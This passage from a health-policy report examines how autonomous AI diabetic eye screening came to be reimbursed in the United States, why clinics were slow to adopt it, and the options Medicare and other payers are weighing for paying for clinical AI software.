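The company and its supporters also won most of what a new medical service needs to earn money. The American Diabetes Association's 2020 standards of care supported the autonomous exam, and the body that maintains the main quality measures for American health plans agreed to count the exam toward them, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. A clinic could therefore bill for the exam and also use it to improve its quality scores.

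A billing code, CPT 92229, followed in January 2021. The insurer Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline* describes the service as retinal imaging with "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report". Medicare at first left the price to its regional contractors. Several chose $54.51, but the one covering Kentucky and Ohio set a lower rate, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology complained about in *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*.

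The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, then set a national payment in its rule for 2022. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, celebrated the decision as historic. CMS had no established way to work out the software's cost, so it used the price of a service it considered comparable, adjusting a contact lens.

AEYE Health, a competitor, puts the average national payment for an autonomous exam in 2025 at about $45 to $55, compared with $17 to $18 for remote reading by a person. AEYE sells autonomous software, so it has reason to present the gap generously. Medicare's general rate for physician services will fall by 2.31% in 2027, according to Kent in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. If nothing else changes, that will lower the payment for an autonomous exam by about a dollar.

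Some clinics can't collect the fee. Medicare and Medicaid pay community health centres, which serve many poorer patients, a single amount per visit, and the eye exam doesn't increase it, according to a calculator that appears to come from AEYE Health. These centres' patients may be the most likely to miss a specialist appointment.

### How often clinics use it

Despite the code, few clinics billed for the exam in its first years. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 for code 92229 by June 2023. Even so, it was one of the most used AI codes in the country.

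A later study in *JAMA Ophthalmology* also found slow adoption in a database of more than 107 million patients at 62 healthcare organisations, according to Sylvia's *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (2024). Accounts differ on what the study's main figure measures. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had eye imaging of any kind, while the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* applies the same figure to AI screening alone.

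The first reading is much more plausible. If a tenth of the patients had diabetes and nearly 5% of those had the AI exam, this one database would contain about half a million AI exams, more than 30 times the number of claims Wu and colleagues found. The true share who had the AI exam was probably far below 5%.

Use has probably risen since. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis of nationwide Medicare claims by the consultancy Manatt, found that claims for AI services in general were increasing. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. But some clinics may rarely use it, so the number of installations is a poor measure of how many patients are tested.

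### Rivals, and patients outside the label

IDx-DR's success with the FDA made things easier for its competitors, who could use the new device category and bill under the same code without having campaigned for it. They still had to run clinical studies, because the category's special controls require them.

| System | US authorisation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | 87% | 90% |
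| EyeArt | 2020 | 96% | 88% |
| AEYE-DS | November 2022 | 93% | 91% |

The EyeArt figures come from the review *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. The AEYE-DS figures come from a 531-person study in the FDA record that Innolitics summarises in *AEYE-DS*. Both rivals appear to miss less disease than IDx-DR, but none of these studies tested all three programs on the same patients, and any program looks more sensitive in a trial whose patients have more advanced disease. AEYE Health has since published results from more than 1,200 patients in three studies (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

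Digital Diagnostics has improved its own product too, with LumineticsGo, which works with a cheaper handheld camera and needs one photograph of each eye instead of two. The company tested it at eight primary care practices in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

None of this extended the exam to children. IDx had given the FDA no data on them, but researchers have since tried the exam with children. At a 2023 workshop, Risa Wolf, who treats children with diabetes, said that offering it in a paediatric clinic raised the screening rate from 49% to 95% (*Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*).

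Wolf and colleagues had also run a randomised trial called ACCESS (unrelated to the Medicare scheme of that name) with 164 people aged 8 to 21. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those whom staff told to see an eye doctor. Of the patients the program flagged, 64% went on to see a specialist.

This is strong evidence that young people get screened when the exam is part of a visit they are already making, but it doesn't establish that the program is accurate for them. False alarms are also a bigger problem in a group with less disease. If 5% of 1,000 young patients had retinopathy and the program performed as it did in adults, it would correctly flag about 44 patients and wrongly flag about 100.

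The FDA cleared a later version of IDx-DR in June 2021 with the same adult indication, according to Innolitics' *K203629*. Only about 1% of Americans with diagnosed diabetes are under 20, so extending the label to this group would bring the company few new customers.

### How weak sales can keep a restriction in place

Low sales do more damage when a restriction can end only after a large study, because fewer hospitals are available to enrol patients. If the study needs 7,000 patients and each participating hospital enrols 500 a year, it takes about eight months with 20 hospitals and three and a half years with four. A company losing $20 million a year would lose $14 million during the shorter study and $70 million during the longer one.

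Because of the restriction, few hospitals buy the machine, so the study runs slowly, and the restriction stays in place while the study is unfinished. The company may eventually and reasonably decide that the wider market is no longer worth the wait, much as Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys with both of its studies incomplete. Extra sales speed up the study only if the new customers also enrol their patients in it.

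IDx-DR avoided this loop because it could act without a specialist from its first day on sale, so it had no expensive requirement that depended on an unfinished study. Its label excluded children and people already diagnosed with retinopathy, but still covered most adults with diabetes. Low use probably delayed evidence about smaller groups of patients, but that delay does not explain why clinics left so many eligible adults unscreened.

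Remote reading by people is a useful comparison because it puts a camera in the same clinics without autonomous software. In one national claims database, its use by providers outside eye care rose from 11,603 encounters in 2011 to only 33,392 in 2020, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*. Something about photographing eyes in primary care seems to hold back both methods.

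Low payment is one possibility. Remote reading paid about $16 or $37 in 2019, depending on the billing code. The autonomous exam pays more, but a small practice does too few of them to earn much. A practice with 2,000 patients might have 210 with diabetes, of whom perhaps 170 qualify. If it examined all 170 every year at $50 each, it would receive $8,500 a year, which would have to cover the camera, the software and staff time.

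The exam also takes longer than taking a single photograph. In IDx-DR's trial, about 35% of patients needed at least one repeat attempt, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. A busy clinic has to find a room and a trained assistant for this during an ordinary appointment. Billing is also still confusing, judging by another clarification of the retinal imaging codes that the AMA published in May 2026 (CPT Assistant, *Coding Clarification*).

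Then someone has to arrange follow-up care, because a patient with retinopathy who never reaches a specialist gains little from a correct result. The FDA also advised patients to keep seeing an eye professional for other conditions such as glaucoma, so the exam does not fully replace those visits, though it was designed to.

These practical problems probably explain more of IDx-DR's slow start than its narrow indication does. No one has compared their effects, for example by paying some clinics higher fees and giving others an assistant to run the camera.

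### Medicare's plans for paying for AI

IDx-DR's experience suggests that many products need a dedicated billing code, but that a code alone is not enough. CMS is now trying to move beyond pricing software one code at a time.

Medicare sets many prices from costs. It can work out what a cotton swab costs or how fast a scanner wears out, but it has more trouble with an algorithm, as Palmer (2026) explained in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*. Developing a program may cost millions, but each additional use costs almost nothing. A price that covered only the additional use would bankrupt the maker, and a price that covered the average cost per use would be highest for the products with the fewest eligible patients.

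In July 2026, CMS proposed an interim payment policy for hospital outpatient departments. The policy would create a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for programs that analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation (Becker's, *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*). CMS would temporarily place these services in the payment groups it uses for new technology (Reed Smith, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). It promised a more developed plan the following year (Discoveries in Health Policy, *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule*, 2026).

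Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule that November, but officials are still asking the industry how to value it, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*. CMS also issued an eight-page roadmap that month, which proposes paying for AI according to results in chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. It calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. It also brings staged autonomy into payment policy, since the administration wants to begin with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it. But the roadmap only sets a direction, and companies can't yet bill Medicare under it.

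Medicare is more reluctant to pay extra for software that only helps a doctor. In *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola says Medicare resists paying for AI that finds lung nodules partly because it overlaps with existing billing codes. An autonomous program avoids this objection if no doctor bills for the same reading. That gives companies a financial reason to remove the doctor, whether or not the evidence supports doing so. Bettelheim raises the problem that Medicare may overpay if it keeps rates that assume a doctor's labour after software has taken over most of the work.

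Another drawback of paying for each use is that it rewards volume. PHTI, a non-profit institute that evaluates health technology, argues in *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) that current payment models hold back valuable clinical AI and raise costs where clinics adopt it. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and increase spending before it produces savings, according to Hughes's *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026).

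Paying for results avoids that incentive but suits some products better than others. The Medicare ACCESS scheme, which CMS extended to more conditions in September (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*), makes monthly payments to companies whose patients improve from their starting point. This could work for a program that lowers blood pressure. It would work badly for one that safely renews statins for healthy people, because success means they stay healthy. Low-risk patients have the least room to improve, so a company restricted to them could do its job perfectly and still show little improvement.

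### Paying while the evidence comes in

An insurer can also cover a product temporarily and make payment depend on data, as Medicare did with the heart-valve registry. Germany has tried this with health apps since 2020. Insurers pay for an app for a year, or sometimes two, while its maker gathers evidence of benefit. Most apps joined the scheme on these provisional terms, and the authorities removed some whose makers could not show a benefit. The scheme lets young companies stay in business long enough to run a study, but insurers spend money on some products that turn out not to work.

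Medicare's add-on payments for new technology don't carry the same obligation to collect data. In August 2026, the company Aidoc announced such a payment for a program that sorts urgent body scans of hospital inpatients (Imaging Technology News, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model*).

CMS is making these payments harder to get. Under an alternative route, companies had only to show that certain products with a special FDA status were costly. CMS is abolishing that route, according to the California Hospital Association's *HPA summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH final rule* (2026), so companies will also have to show that these products are a substantial clinical improvement. This protects Medicare from paying for expensive products that are no better than older ones. But a company with a restricted product may need the money to produce that evidence. A payment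 that lasted two years, and continued only if the company enrolled an agreed number of patients in a study, would meet both concerns better.

### Public buyers and public studies

A government can instead buy the product, which guarantees the maker a market and lets the government require every site to report its results. England put £21 million into AI for chest scans and X-rays in 2023. Ramsay and colleagues (2025) followed 66 NHS hospital trusts in the programme and found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. A third of the trusts were still not using the software in June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete. Public money solved the problem of price, but staff still had to connect the software to old computer systems and win over busy clinicians, much as American clinics had to fit an eye camera into their day.

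Public funding of studies has a better record. The US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the trials that supported extending the use of Tandem's insulin pump from adults to schoolchildren and then to toddlers. Tandem still had to apply for each wider indication, but it did not have to recover the full cost of the research from a small group of new customers. For a restricted AI system, a public funder could pay for the research that sales are least likely to support, such as a silent trial in frail patients. The funder should first get the company to agree to apply for a wider label if the results are good. Otherwise the evidence may go unused, as has happened so far with eye exams for young people.

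### Choosing a first indication that can support a business

The cheapest remedy is to choose the first indication with the eventual buyer in mind. A clinic that sees only 170 eligible patients benefits little from there being tens of millions nationally. Software that needs on-site equipment requires enough cases at each site. A service delivered through an app, such as prescription renewal, can draw patients from a whole state and serve them with one team of doctors.

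A company that wants to earn more from a restricted product would usually be safer adding tasks of similar risk than admitting sicker patients, which would defeat the purpose of starting with low risk. For example, an eye camera that could also screen safely for glaucoma would earn more from the same patients with the same assistant, provided the company tested the second use properly.

Letting software advise on patients outside its low-risk group could also help to pay for it. If a hospital used X-ray software to advise on every patient, for example, the income would support the company while it gathered evidence for more autonomy. In the United States, this depends on hospitals being willing to pay for the advice themselves, because Medicare often won't pay extra for it. Many health systems prefer to spend their AI budgets on administrative work, which Bettelheim reports has a more reliable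 financial return.
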